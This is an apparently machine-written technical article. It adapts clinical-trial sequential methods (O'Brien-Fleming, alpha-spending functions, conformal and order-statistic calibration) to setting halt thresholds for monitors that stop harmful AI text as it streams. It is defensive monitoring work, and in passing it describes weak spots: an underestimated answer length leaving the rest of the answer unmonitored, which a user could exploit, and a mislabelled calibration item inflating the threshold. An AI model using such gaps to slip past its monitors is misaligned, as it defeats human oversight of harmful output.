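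### Why trialists usually prefer O'Brien-Fleming

According to Sokolova and Sokolov, group sequential methods remain the default for many confirmatory trials when researchers can fix the looks in advance. An earlier review, cited by He, Yu and colleagues (2026) in *From aggressive to conservative early stopping in Bayesian group sequential designs*, found that about 61% of published group sequential trials use O'Brien-Fleming boundaries or a close approximation. One attraction of these boundaries is that adding interim looks barely increases the maximum sample size and leaves the last threshold close to the usual 1.96.

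Trialists also distrust early results because a small sample can show a large effect by chance. In the 90%-power design above, a Pocock trial can stop at the first look only if the observed effect is at least 1.5 times the assumed size. If the assumed size is correct, every trial that stops there exaggerates the benefit. An O'Brien-Fleming trial that stops at its second look also shows an effect at least 1.5 times the assumed size, but only about 12% of trials stop that early, whereas 21% of Pocock trials stop at the first look.

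A constant threshold on a probability can behave like Pocock's boundary. He, Yu and colleagues redesigned HYPRESS, a German trial of hydrocortisone for severe sepsis, to stop whenever the posterior probability of a benefit exceeded 0.989. With three looks, this constant threshold had a 1.03% chance of a false positive at the first look, compared with 0.13% under Haybittle-Peto and 0.01% under an O'Brien-Fleming-type boundary, but it also had a 29% chance of detecting a real effect at that look. Raising the threshold for the early looks and lowering it for the later ones brought the design closer to O'Brien-Fleming.

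Trialists have a weaker preference for late stopping when they are looking for harm. The protocol for *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety* of chloroquine and two other treatments used an O'Brien-Fleming-type boundary for benefit but a Pocock-type one for serious adverse events. At the first look, with a quarter of the patients enrolled, the z-score had to reach 4.33 to cross the boundary for benefit but only 2.37 to cross the one for harm. The investigators accepted a less conservative boundary for harm because the trial did not aim to prove definitively that the drugs were harmful.

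## How do alpha-spending functions handle unplanned looks, and do they fit a growing text?

Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming boundaries require the designer to fix the number of looks in advance and space them evenly. An operator cannot do that for an answer whose length is unknown until the model stops writing. Clinical trials have a milder form of this problem because their review boards do not always meet on schedule. Trials handle it with an *alpha-spending function*, which sets how much of the allowed error the looks may use by each stage but leaves their number and timing open.

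### Releasing the error in stages

Alpha-spending functions grew out of the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which gave 3,837 patients either propranolol or a placebo. Its board planned seven meetings and used an O'Brien-Fleming boundary. At the sixth meeting the z-score was 2.82 against a threshold of 2.23, and the board stopped the trial almost a year early. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, recount the criticism that followed. The boundary assumes the same number of deaths between meetings, but the board met on calendar dates, so the number varied. It was also unclear which thresholds would have applied if the board had met again a month later.

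Lan and DeMets (1983), in *Discrete Sequential Boundaries for Clinical Trials*, proposed choosing an increasing function α(t) before the trial starts. It equals 0 when the information fraction t is 0 and reaches alpha when t is 1. The first threshold uses whatever error the function has released by the first look, and the second uses only what it has released since then:

P(Z_1 ≥ c_1) = α(t_1)

P(Z_1 < c_1 and Z_2 ≥ c_2) = α(t_2) − α(t_1)

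Later looks follow the same pattern. All the figures below are for a one-sided alpha of 0.025 unless stated otherwise.

*Statistical Monitoring of Clinical Trials* (Proschan, Lan and Wittes, 2006) works through an example with the linear function α(t) = 0.025t. The first look is at t = 0.2, where the function allows a false-positive probability of 0.005. A standard normal variable exceeds 2.576 with that probability, so the stopping threshold c_1 is 2.576. In 10,000 trials of a useless treatment, about 50 would stop at this look.

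The second look comes at t = 0.5. The function has now released 0.0125, so 75 more trials may stop. The z-scores at the two looks have a correlation of √(0.2/0.5) = 0.63, and solving numerically with this correlation gives c_2 = 2.377. About 87 of the 10,000 trials exceed 2.377 at the second look, but 12 of them have already stopped, which leaves the 75. Ignoring this overlap would have given a threshold of 2.43. If the third look is the last, the remaining 125 false positives give a threshold of 2.141.

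The first two thresholds would be the same whether one more look followed or twenty.

### Functions in common use

The most popular function imitates the O'Brien-Fleming boundary:

α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z_{α/2} / √t)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and z_{α/2} is the value that the variable exceeds with probability α/2. For α = 0.025, z_{α/2} is 2.241.

Proschan and colleagues derive the formula by adding more and more looks to an O'Brien-Fleming design, which stops a trial when the accumulated total reaches a fixed line. By the halfway point, the boundary has used 0.21% of error with four looks and 0.18% with eight. As looks are added, the error used over time approaches a smooth curve. The formula's factor of 2 comes from symmetry, because once a random total has touched the line, it is equally likely to be above or below it at any later time. The chance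 of having touched the line by time t is therefore twice the chance of being above it at time t.

The same derivation fails for Pocock's boundary. With endless looks its constant threshold rises to infinity, and all of the error goes at the very start. Lan and DeMets instead chose a logarithmic curve that resembles Pocock's spending for a moderate number of looks:

α(t) = α × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

It releases 62% of alpha by the halfway point. A third option is the power family, α(t) = α × t^m, where m = 1 gives the linear function and a larger m leaves more of alpha for later looks. *Sequential Design with Derived Win Statistics* (Zhang and Wu, 2024) uses m = 2 for trials that rank several outcomes by importance. With five equally spaced looks, m = 2 releases a cumulative 4%, 16%, 36%, 64% and 100% of alpha, and the first two thresholds are 3.09 and 2.71.

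The table shows three alpha-spending functions with five equally spaced looks. It lists the new false positives at each look per 10,000 trials of a useless treatment.

| Look | O'Brien-Fleming type: false positives | Threshold | Pocock type: false positives | Threshold | Linear: false positives | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 4.88 | 74 | 2.44 | 50 | 2.58 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.36 | 57 | 2.43 | 50 | 2.49 |
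| 3 | 34 | 2.68 | 46 | 2.41 | 50 | 2.41 |
| 4 | 84 | 2.29 | 39 | 2.40 | 50 | 2.34 |
| 5 | 128 | 2.03 | 34 | 2.39 | 50 | 2.28 |

The first two O'Brien-Fleming-type thresholds in the 1983 paper are 4.90 and 3.35, which differ slightly from the values later software gives. Confusing the one-sided and two-sided versions causes larger errors. For a two-sided test at 0.05, Lan and DeMets halve alpha and apply the one-sided boundary in both directions, which gives the thresholds above. Putting 0.05 straight into the formula instead gives 4.23, 2.89, 2.30, 1.96 and 1.74, which allow twice as many false positives in each direction.

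Lan and DeMets found their O'Brien-Fleming-type function very conservative at the start and suggested capping the threshold at 3.5. In the 0.05 version, the cap lowers the first threshold from 4.23 to 3.50, raises the second only from 2.89 to 2.91, and leaves the other three unchanged.

### Moving a look or adding one

Suppose a board has planned five equally spaced looks with the O'Brien-Fleming-type function, but the second meeting is delayed from t = 0.4 to t = 0.5.

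| Look | Planned t | Threshold | Actual t | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 4.88 | 0.2 | 4.88 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 3.36 | 0.5 | 2.96 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 2.68 | 0.6 | 2.71 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.29 | 0.8 | 2.29 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.03 | 1.0 | 2.03 |

By the time of the late meeting, the function allows 15 false positives per 10,000 trials instead of 4, so the second threshold is lower. It then allows only 23 more by the third look, instead of the planned 34, so the third threshold rises slightly. The total allowed across all looks is still 250.

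*An introduction to group sequential methods* (2023) notes that the approach also allows unplanned looks. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial relied on this flexibility. Its board reviewed the data at unscheduled times and ended the trial because of unexpected harm, when less than 10% of the expected events had occurred.

Proschan and colleagues show that a second look soon after the first needs only a slightly higher threshold. Some board members have worried that it would need a far higher one, because the function releases almost no error between the two looks. If a look at t = 0.60 has a threshold of 2.68, an extra look at t = 0.61 has one of 2.73. Very few trials with a z-score below 2.68 at the first look can have passed 2.73 by the second, so a small error allowance is enough. This depends on the z-score changing little when little new data has arrived.

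### Looking again because the last score was high

The timing of a look may depend on the calendar, staffing or how fast patients enrol, but must not depend on the results. The calculation of each threshold assumes that the look would have happened at that time whatever the earlier z-scores were. A board that meets early because the last z-score nearly crossed the boundary breaks this assumption.

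In trials, adding looks in response to the data usually raises the error rate only slightly. Lan and DeMets later simulated boards that doubled the number of remaining looks whenever the z-score came within 20% of its threshold, and the error rate hardly changed. Proschan and two colleagues searched for the timing that would inflate the error rate most. With the usual spending functions, they could raise it by only about 10%, for example from 2.5% to 2.75%. DeMets and Lan cite the same study as showing that deliberate abuse can double alpha, but they add that this does not apply to the functions in common use. The risk comes from functions that release a lot of error suddenly.

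If a monitor checks every 200 tokens but switches to every 50 after a suspicious score, the timing of its looks depends on earlier results. The reassuring trial findings may not apply to it, because a monitor's score can jump within a few tokens. Suppose 10% of harmless answers discuss poisons. Each look flags 2% of these at random and never flags any other harmless answer. With four looks per answer, the false halt rate is 0.8%. If the poison-related answers raise suspicion and get 16 looks each at the same threshold, the rate rises to 2.8%. The average number of looks per answer rises only from 4 to 5.2, but the extra looks all fall on the harmless answers most likely to be halted.

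An operator can still choose when to look based on suspicion. The operator first sets a threshold for every position where the monitor might look, as if it always looked at all of them, and then skips most of them when the scores are low. Skipping looks can only reduce false halts, so the false halt rate stays within alpha. However, the thresholds are higher than the sparse schedule would need on its own.

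*Adding* the errors instead of calculating their overlap gives a similar guarantee. *EvoSteer* (2026), which makes many comparisons and looks at each one repeatedly, reserves a fixed share of alpha for every planned look. For a single comparison in one direction, its rule reduces to testing look number n at

p ≤ α / (n(n + 1))

The shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on, and they never add up to more than 1. Like the Bonferroni correction, this method works however the looks are correlated, even if earlier results determine whether a planned look takes place. However, the p-value at each look must itself be valid, and it may not be if the operator chooses where to look after seeing a spike. The thresholds also become strict quickly. With an alpha of 2%, the first look can flag at most 1% of harmless generations, and the tenth only 0.018%.

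Looks at natural breaks in the text are harder to classify. *SentGuard* checks after each sentence, so its schedule depends on the text and doesn't use the score. But a numbered list of short instructions triggers many looks in quick succession, and such lists may also score higher than ordinary prose.

### The length of an unfinished answer

Alpha-spending functions work even when the timing of the looks is uncertain, as *The Statistical Compass* (2026) also notes. They handle uncertainty about the total amount of information less well. *YEAST* (2024) notes that the flexible schedule relies on a maximum fixed in advance. In a trial, that maximum is a target number of patients or deaths. For a generation, the operator can use either the maximum number of tokens the model may write or an estimate of how many it will write.

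The maximum is safe but wasteful. Suppose the limit is 4,000 tokens and the gardener's answer ends at 800, when t is only 0.2. By then the functions have released very different shares of alpha:

| Function | Share of alpha released by token 800 of 4,000 |
|---|---|
| O'Brien-Fleming type | 0.002% |
| Power family, m = 2 | 4% |
| Linear | 20% |
| Pocock type | 30% |

Under the O'Brien-Fleming-type function, the lowest threshold applied to this answer is 4.88, and about one harmless answer in two million would exceed it. The monitor therefore makes almost no false halts on short answers, but it needs very strong evidence to stop a short harmful one. A function that spends alpha early suits this clock better.

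An accurate length estimate avoids the waste, but an overestimate leaves some alpha unspent. If the operator predicts 1,600 tokens and the answer ends at 800, the O'Brien-Fleming-type function has released 6% of alpha and the linear function 50%. An underestimate is worse, because *Spending functions*, a guide to the gsDesign software, defines the function as equal to alpha at t = 1 and beyond. If the operator predicts 800 tokens and the model writes 2,000, no alpha is left to spend after token 800, and the last 60% of the answer is effectively unmonitored. A user who wants harmful text could exploit this with a request that looks as if it needs only a short reply.

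Trials sometimes revise the expected total amount of data midway. *Clinical trials with interim analyses* (2024) explains how to handle a final analysis that has more or less data than planned. The statisticians leave the error already spent unchanged and recompute only what remains. Suppose a monitor uses the linear function with an alpha of 2.5% and an estimated length of 800 tokens. By token 400 it has spent 1.25%. If the estimate then rises to 1,600, the function would have allowed only 0.625% by that point, but the monitor cannot recover the excess. It has 1.25% left for the remaining 1,200 tokens.

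The revision must not depend on the results either. The same paper warns that a team that delays its final analysis because an earlier one did not show success will inflate the error unless it adjusts the thresholds. Keeping the revision independent of the results is difficult for text, because words that raise a monitor's score can also show that the answer will be long, as a detailed set of instructions does.

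*EvoSteer*'s series avoids the problem because it doesn't require knowing the total in advance. It spends 80% of alpha by the fourth look and 95% by the twentieth, and always leaves some for the next look.

Another technique from trials separates two uses of the information fraction, which usually determines both how much error the function has released and how correlated the looks are. Proschan and colleagues describe a six-year trial that expects 100 deaths. Its statisticians spend alpha by calendar time because they know the end date but not the final number of deaths. The first look comes after one year and 25 deaths, and the second after two years and 60 deaths. The function has released almost no error by the first look and 0.0001 by the second, which gives thresholds of 5.36 and 3.72. The correlation between the looks is √(25/60) whether the trial ends with 100 deaths or 150, because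 the total cancels out. An operator can likewise spend alpha by token count without assuming that token counts also determine how the scores are correlated.

### Unequal evidence in equal stretches of text

In a trial, the information fraction measures how close the estimate is to its final precision. Zhang and Wu calculate it by dividing the variance of the final estimate by the variance of the current one. If the patients are similar, each adds about the same amount of information. A monitor is not estimating a fixed quantity such as a drug's effect, and 200 tokens can add a great deal of evidence or almost none. The first 200 tokens of the gardener's answer, about storage, reveal little about whether it will turn into instructions for poisoning someone, but a single later sentence could make that clear.

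Some evidence suggests that early tokens often carry more than their share of the information. Mishra and colleagues' classifiers lost little performance when given only the first 30% of each response. Under the trial model, a real effect at t = 0.3 produces an average z-score only 55% as large as at the end. The two measures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that token count was a poor measure of accumulated information in that dataset. If so, an O'Brien-Fleming-type function would hold back the error allowance at a stage when the monitor could already use it.

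The error guarantee can hold even when tokens carry unequal amounts of evidence. If the other assumptions held and the operator knew the true correlations, alpha could be spent according to any measure of progress, as in the trial that used calendar time. A poor measure would then reduce power or cause delay. The guarantee fails when the operator calculates the correlations from token counts using a formula that is wrong.

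### Scores that do not accumulate

The trial formula assumes *independent increments*, meaning that what each new group of patients adds to the total does not depend on what came before. Sokolova and Sokolov say the resulting joint normal pattern is the typical assumption of group sequential tests. Zhu and Hu (2010), in *Sequential Monitoring of Response-Adaptive Randomized Clinical Trials*, proved that the pattern still holds in large trials that keep changing the odds of assigning each treatment as results arrive. The theory therefore applies to quite complicated designs, but their proof still assumes that patients' responses are independent and, within each treatment, follow the same distribution.

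Tokens do not meet that condition, because a model chooses each one based on all those before it. The score is not a running total either. The gardener's score fell at the third look because the first-aid advice changed how the monitor scored the earlier passage about symptoms, whereas later patients in a trial do not change the results of earlier ones. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) describes isolated spikes in token-by-token scores that flag healthy responses, and these do not fit the theory either.

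*The SEQDESIGN Procedure*, a manual page for the SAS statistics software, states that its group sequential methods are inappropriate when the increments are not independent. For such trials, DeMets and Lan recommend more complicated numerical integration or simulation.

The size of the error depends on the actual correlation between scores. The next table shows results for the five-equal-look thresholds, assuming that harmless scores at any single look follow the standard bell curve.

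| Relation between looks | O'Brien-Fleming type | Pocock type |
|---|---|---|
| Identical scores | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Accumulating data, as in a trial | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Independent scores | 3.6% | 3.9% |

The O'Brien-Fleming-type thresholds are less sensitive because most of their false halts come from the last one or two looks. The problem grows with the number of looks. With ten looks, Pocock's constant threshold of 2.56 would produce a false halt rate of about 5% on independent scores, twice the intended rate.

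Departures from the correlation that the trial calculation assumes between scores matter most when looks are close together. At the extra look at t = 0.61, the function releases 0.03% of error and the calculation gives a threshold of 2.73. If the score at that look were independent of the previous one, about 0.32% of harmless generations would exceed 2.73, roughly ten times the allowance. A monitor that checks every token relies on the assumed correlation at almost every look. Its scores are not fully independent, but the spikes make them less smooth than the theory requires.

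### Harmless answers of many kinds

A trial's null hypothesis describes a single situation, in which the treatment has no effect. Because treatment is assigned at random, statisticians can derive the z-score's distribution under that hypothesis without data from earlier trials. The monitor's null hypothesis, that the text stays harmless to the end, covers poems, tax advice and the gardener's question about insecticide, and nothing guarantees that their scores follow the same distribution.

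Suppose that the scores of 95% of harmless answers follow a standard bell curve, and that the other 5%, which concern toxicology, score two standard deviations higher on average. An operator computes the mean and standard deviation of all the harmless scores together, converts each score to a z-score and applies Pocock's threshold of 2.41. At a single look, 0.8% of scores would exceed the threshold if they all followed one bell curve. In this mixture, about 1.5% exceed it, and nearly four-fifths of these false halts fall on the toxicology answers, about 23% of which are halted.

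Collecting more harmless answers does not solve this problem. It lets the operator estimate the mixture more accurately, but the mixture keeps its long upper tail, where the threshold lies. A trial's z-score, by contrast, averages many independent responses, so its distribution approaches a bell curve as patients accumulate.

### What a monitor can keep

The idea of a budget still works despite all of these problems. A spending function divides the total false halt rate among the looks. Each false halt has only one first crossing, so the probabilities of a false first crossing at each look add up to the total rate however the scores behave. Lan and DeMets noted in 1983 that their method works for any process whose crossing probabilities can be calculated, not just the standard random process of trial theory.

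An operator can also still choose when to spend the error budget. They can accept most false halts early, while little of a harmful answer has reached the user, or late, when the monitor has more text to judge. The rules against taking back spent error and changing the schedule in response to a high score still apply. If harm can start midway through an answer, the operator has a reason to keep some of the budget for the end.

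The thresholds of 4.88, 3.36, 2.68, 2.29 and 2.03 do not apply to a monitor, and neither do Pocock's constants. Both were calculated for normally distributed scores with a correlation of √(t_j/t_k) between looks j and k, and there is no reason to expect a monitor's scores to fit that description. Thresholds have to be set from measured scores instead, for example by counting first crossings among generations known to be harmless.

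Companies that test changes to their websites already do something similar with *A/A tests*, in which both groups of users see the same version, so every apparent difference is a false positive. *Let Them Peek* (2026) uses these tests to measure both the false-positive rate and the correlation between daily looks. The tests are a valid reference because they draw on the same population as the real experiments, run for the same duration, and divide and record traffic in the same way. Complete harmless generations can serve as a reference for a monitor if they resemble the traffic it will check.

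## How can a threshold be set from complete harmless generations?

An operator collects harmless generations and has the monitor score each one to the end without halting it. The operator records the highest score in each generation, then chooses one of these highest scores as the threshold so that few of the others exceed it.

### One number per generation

Suppose a monitor uses the same threshold c at every look. It halts a generation at some look exactly when the generation's highest score is above c:

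at least one score above c ⇔ highest score above c

For the gardener's answer, only the highest score of 0.71 matters. The other three scores make no difference.

The false halt rate at threshold c is the share of harmless generations whose highest score is above c. This share already includes the effect of any correlation between looks, so the operator doesn't need to model it. The highest of 16 scores is barely higher than the highest of four if neighbouring looks nearly always agree, but much higher if isolated spikes are common.

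The method also works with irregular schedules, provided that the replay follows the same rules as the live monitor. For example, the monitor can check more often after a suspicious score, which would invalidate the calculation behind alpha-spending functions. The operator also does not have to predict a generation's length, because the calibration set contains long and short generations and each contributes one number.

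The score at each check can summarise the whole generation so far. In *In-Ride Alcohol-Impairment Detection in E-Scooterists with False-Alarm Control*, Capuccini and Pai (2026) score a rider's movements every second for signs of drunkenness and keep a running average. They set the alarm threshold from the peak of this average in each sober ride. With a false alarm limit of 2.3%, their detector caught 91% of rides at a target blood alcohol level of 0.08% and half of those at 0.05%, with median detection times of 25 and 27 seconds respectively.

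### The conformal quantile

*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing in the late 1990s, uses past scores to set a limit that a future score will rarely exceed. For a monitor, the procedure is:

1. Collect n harmless generations that played no part in building the monitor. This is the *calibration set*.
2. Run the monitor over each generation to the end and record the highest score.
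3. Sort the n highest scores from lowest to highest.
4. Calculate k = (n + 1)(1 − alpha), rounded up, and use the score in position k as the threshold.
5. Halt a new generation at the first look where its score is strictly above the threshold.

The probability of halting a new harmless generation is then at most alpha, as Capuccini and Pai prove. If the new generation and the n old ones all come from the same source and there are no ties, the new generation's highest score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. The monitor halts the new generation only if that score is above the threshold, which has probability (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1). Rounding k up keeps this probability at or below alpha.

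With 199 harmless generations and an alpha of 1%, k is 198, so the threshold is the second-highest score. A new harmless generation exceeds it only if its score ranks first or second among all 200, which has a probability of 2/200, or 1%.

The "+ 1" matters most when the calibration set is small. Suppose an operator has 100 harmless generations and picks the lowest threshold that halts no more than 1% of them. That threshold is the second-highest score, which one generation exceeds. A new harmless generation has two chances in 101 of exceeding it, so the expected false halt rate is nearly 2%. The conformal rule uses the highest score, which gives an expected rate of 0.99%. As Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) explain in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, the error rate on the calibration data is only a noisy estimate of the true rate. The operator therefore has to aim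 for a slightly lower error rate on that data, alpha − (1 − alpha)/n.

The same ranking gives a p-value that allows for repeated looks:

p = (1 + number of calibration generations with an equal or higher highest score) / (n + 1)

If four of the 199 calibration generations reach 0.71 or more, the gardener's answer has a p-value of 5/200, or 2.5%, so the monitor would not halt it at an alpha of 1%. The earlier example gave a p-value of about 1% because it treated the second look as the only one. The new calculation compares the answer's highest score with the highest scores of other generations, which also had several chances to score high.

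### When a false halt costs only part of an answer

So far, every false halt has counted the same. An operator may care more about a halt that destroys most of an answer than about one just before the end. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the conformal method to losses of different sizes. The operator assigns each harmless generation a loss between 0 and some maximum B, and chooses the lowest threshold for which

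(n / (n + 1)) × average loss in the calibration set + B / (n + 1) ≤ alpha

The second term assigns the next generation the largest possible loss. The expected loss on a new generation is then at most alpha, averaged over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that conformal risk control gives the same threshold as the conformal quantile when the loss is 1 for a false halt and 0 otherwise. Schirmer and colleagues use this loss for language models, so their conformal risk control monitor uses the conformal quantile as its threshold.

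The loss can also be graded, for example as the share of a harmless answer that the user never receives when the text streams as the model writes it. In the earlier replay of 1,000 harmless generations, the monitor halted 8 after a quarter of the text, 6 after half, 4 after three-quarters and 2 at the end. The average loss is (8 × 75% + 6 × 50% + 4 × 25%) / 1,000, or 1%. With B = 100%, the left side of the formula is 1.099%. The threshold therefore meets a limit of 1.1% on lost text, although its false halt rate in the replay was 2%. This measure may understate the loss to the user, since half an answer can be useless.

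The loss must never increase when the threshold rises. Both losses above meet this condition, because a higher threshold can only delay or prevent a halt. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if a loss can increase with the threshold, its expected value can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever limit the operator chose.

An operator can also calibrate on harmful generations to limit the miss rate. The threshold must be low enough that few harmful generations have a highest score below it. Schirmer and colleagues tested this and kept the miss rate within its limit, but false halts were frequent when the limit was strict. A single threshold can keep both error rates within their limits only if the monitor separates harmless from harmful generations well enough.

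### A guarantee for one calibration set

The conformal guarantee holds on average over many possible calibration sets, but an operator normally has only one. If the harmless generations in that set happen to have low scores, the threshold will be too low and the false halt rate will stay above alpha until the operator recalibrates.

With 99 harmless generations and an alpha of 1%, the threshold is the highest of the 99 scores. The false halt rate averages 1% over repeated draws of the calibration set, but it exceeds 1% in about 37% of draws, 2% in 14% and 3% in 5%.

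With a larger calibration set, the actual error rate is likely to be closer to the target, alpha. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the exact distribution of the actual rate and recommends about 1,000 calibration examples for most purposes. At an alpha of 10%, that many examples typically keep the actual rate between 8% and 12%. The variation is larger relative to alpha at the lower rates that monitors need. With 999 harmless generations and an alpha of 1%, the same distribution gives a false halt rate between about 0.5% and 1.6% for nine out of ten calibration sets.

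In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) set a threshold from successful agent runs with a nominal false alarm rate of 10%, and note that this bound holds only in expectation. With the same nominal rate, the share of failed runs flagged varied widely across four benchmarks, from 56.1% to 93.0%, averaged over several versions of their monitor.

An operator who wants more certainty can choose a second number, delta, to limit the probability that the calibration set produces a threshold whose true rate of false halts exceeds alpha. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) set out this guarantee for conformal methods. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) developed a version for classifiers in which one kind of error matters more than the other.

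Their rule also picks one of the sorted scores, but higher up the list. Statisticians call the values in a sorted list *order statistics*, which gives the order-statistic rule its name. For a monitor, the steps are:

1. Record and sort the highest scores of n harmless generations, as before.
2. Find the largest number m for which a binomial variable with n trials and success probability alpha is m or less with probability at most delta.
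3. Use the score that exactly m calibration generations rank above as the threshold. If no m qualifies, set no threshold.

If a threshold's true false halt rate were above alpha, the chance that m or fewer of the n calibration generations exceed it would be at most delta. With 1,000 harmless generations, an alpha of 1% and a delta of 5%, m is 4. The conformal quantile would allow 9 generations to exceed the threshold.

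Tong and colleagues showed the difference with 1,000 simulated data sets, each containing about 500 examples of the class whose errors they wanted to limit. They first chose the lowest threshold with an observed error rate of at most 5%. Only about half of these thresholds had a true error rate below 5%, and cross-validation did no better. With the order-statistic rule, at least 95% of the thresholds met the limit.

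*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) takes a more general approach. It calculates an upper confidence bound on the error rate at each possible threshold, then picks the lowest threshold where the bound is below alpha both there and at every higher threshold. With the exact binomial bound and a yes-or-no loss, this is the same as the order-statistic rule. Schirmer and colleagues use the Hoeffding-Bentkus bound instead.

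The extra certainty requires a higher threshold, which reduces detection somewhat. The table compares the two rules for an alpha of 1% and a delta of 5%, listing how many calibration generations may exceed the threshold and the false halt rate to expect on average.

| Harmless generations | Conformal: may exceed | Average rate | Order statistic: may exceed | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0 | 1% | no threshold | – |
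| 299 | 2 | 1% | 0 | 0.33% |
| 1,000 | 9 | 1% | 4 | 0.50% |
| 10,000 | 99 | 1% | 83 | 0.84% |

The order-statistic rule leaves less of the allowance unused as the calibration set grows. On average, it leaves two-thirds unused with 299 generations and about a sixth with 10,000.

### How many harmless generations are enough?

Each rule needs a minimum number of harmless generations for calibration. With fewer, even the highest observed score is too low to serve as a threshold. The conformal quantile needs at least 1/alpha − 1 generations. The order-statistic rule needs n generations such that (1 − alpha)^n ≤ delta, which means n ≥ ln(delta) / ln(1 − alpha).

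The operator can also apply the Bonferroni correction to measured scores by dividing alpha by the number of looks, T, and setting a separate conformal threshold at each look. Jing, Hsu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* that this needs at least T/alpha − 1 harmless generations.

| Method | alpha = 1% | alpha = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal quantile of the highest scores | 99 | 1,999 |
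| Order-statistic rule, delta = 5% | 299 | 5,990 |
| Bonferroni split over 50 looks | 4,999 | 99,999 |

The number of checks per generation does not affect the first two rows. At an alpha of 1%, a monitor that checks each generation a thousand times still needs only 99 or 299 harmless generations.

An alpha as low as 0.05% is useful when harm is rare. In the earlier example with 1 harmful generation in 10,000, lowering the false halt rate from 1% to 0.05% raises the share of halts that are correct from about 1% to about 17%, if the monitor still catches every harmful generation.

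The binomial calculation needs far fewer calibration generations than simpler bounds do. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* also gives a cruder bound, which requires more than −ln(delta) / (2 × alpha²) generations. For an alpha of 1% and a delta of 5%, that is about 15,000, compared with 299 for the binomial calculation.

With too few generations, the correct threshold is infinite and the monitor never halts. Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases for one agent benchmark, but an alpha of 10% with a delta of 5% requires 29. The paper therefore reports that no threshold could be certified, rather than presenting the resulting false alarm rate of zero as a success. The conformal quantile needs only 9 cases at that alpha, so it would have produced a finite threshold, but without the 1 − delta guarantee.

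Sadhuka and colleagues also wanted the order-statistic rule to limit the average false halt rate. This average is at most alpha + delta, so they give 90% of the total allowance to alpha and 10% to delta. For a total of 1%, this raises the minimum number of harmless generations from 299 to 765. The split is more cautious than necessary because a small delta already puts the average below alpha, as the table of average rates illustrates.

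An operator should calibrate on many more generations than the minimum. With only the minimum, the threshold is the highest score in the calibration set, so one unusual generation determines it. If that generation is a harmful one mislabelled as harmless, the threshold may be so high that the monitor misses most harmful generations, even though the false halt rate would still be low.

More data does not help if the scores are too coarse. Suppose a monitor rates each prefix from 1 to 10, and 5% of harmless generations reach 10 at least once. With an alpha of 1%, the threshold is 10. The monitor halts only when a score is above the threshold, so it never halts. If it halted at 10 instead, it would stop 5% of harmless generations.

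Sadhuka and colleagues calibrated a monitor's raw scores on a question-answering dataset for a false halt rate of up to 40%. The monitor stopped only 12% of the runs that would have succeeded, and caught 36% of the failures. Tied scores may explain why the false halt rate was so far below the limit. For two of the paper's three agents, a language model wrote each score as a probability in text, and such models tend to repeat the same few numbers.

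### Eighteen looks at an image

Jing and colleagues compared calibration of the highest score against the Bonferroni correction in a *diffusion model*, an image generator that starts with random noise and removes some of it at each step. These models sometimes reproduce a training image almost exactly, which is called memorisation. The monitor checked each of 18 steps for signs that the model was heading towards a copy. A false halt here means stopping an image that would have been new.

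The model's training data contained 50,000 small photographs, plus 50 extra copies of each of 100 images to encourage memorisation. Jing and colleagues generated 25,000 images and used a copy-detection program to compare each one with its nearest training image. They labelled 2,881 images as memorised and 5,104 as new, and excluded the other 17,015, which were not clearly either.

They built two monitors from different internal signals. One, trF, reflects how sharply the model's probability peaks around the image, and the other, StD, measures how unevenly a layer of the network responds. For each signal, a small neural network used the values so far to estimate the probability that the final image would be a copy. They set thresholds with 383 new images and measured false halts on another 383, repeating this with five random splits. The table shows the averages for an alpha of 5%.

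| Signal | Calibration | False halt rate | Memorised images caught | Average noise level at decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trF | Bonferroni | 2.1% | 99.4% | 5.33 |
| trF | Highest score | 4.4% | 99.8% | 5.41 |
| StD | Bonferroni | 1.7% | 99.4% | 4.90 |
| StD | Highest score | 5.0% | 99.6% | 7.68 |

Noise falls from 80 at the first step to 0.002 at the last, so a higher noise level means an earlier decision. Calibrating the highest score used nearly all of the 5% false-halt allowance, while Bonferroni used less than half. Detection was almost the same with both methods. Calibrating the highest score led to clearly earlier decisions with StD but hardly earlier ones with trF, where the difference was smaller than the variation between splits.

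Bonferroni wastes part of the allowance because it counts the same false halt several times. With 383 calibration images, its threshold at each step is the highest calibration score at that step, which a new harmless image has a 1 in 384 chance of exceeding. Over 18 steps, these chances add up to 4.7%. That sum counts every crossing, although the monitor can halt an image only once and an image that looks suspicious at one step often looks suspicious at the next. Dividing 4.7% by the observed rates suggests that falsely halted images would have crossed between two and three of the 18 thresholds on average.

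Calibrating the highest score halts earlier largely because it uses more of the allowed false halt rate. For trF, Bonferroni at an alpha of 10% had an actual false halt rate of 4.5%, almost the same as the 4.4% that calibrating the highest score reached at an alpha of 5%. At these settings, Bonferroni halted slightly earlier, at an average noise level of 5.92 compared with 5.41. But an operator could not have known that doubling alpha was safe without counting false halts over complete generations, which calibrating the highest score already does.

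The detection rates above 99% are probably a poor guide to how well a text monitor would perform, because a chatbot's monitor cannot set aside borderline answers. Jing and colleagues left out the 68% of images that were hardest to classify, and they claim no guarantee for those cases.

### What calibration assumes

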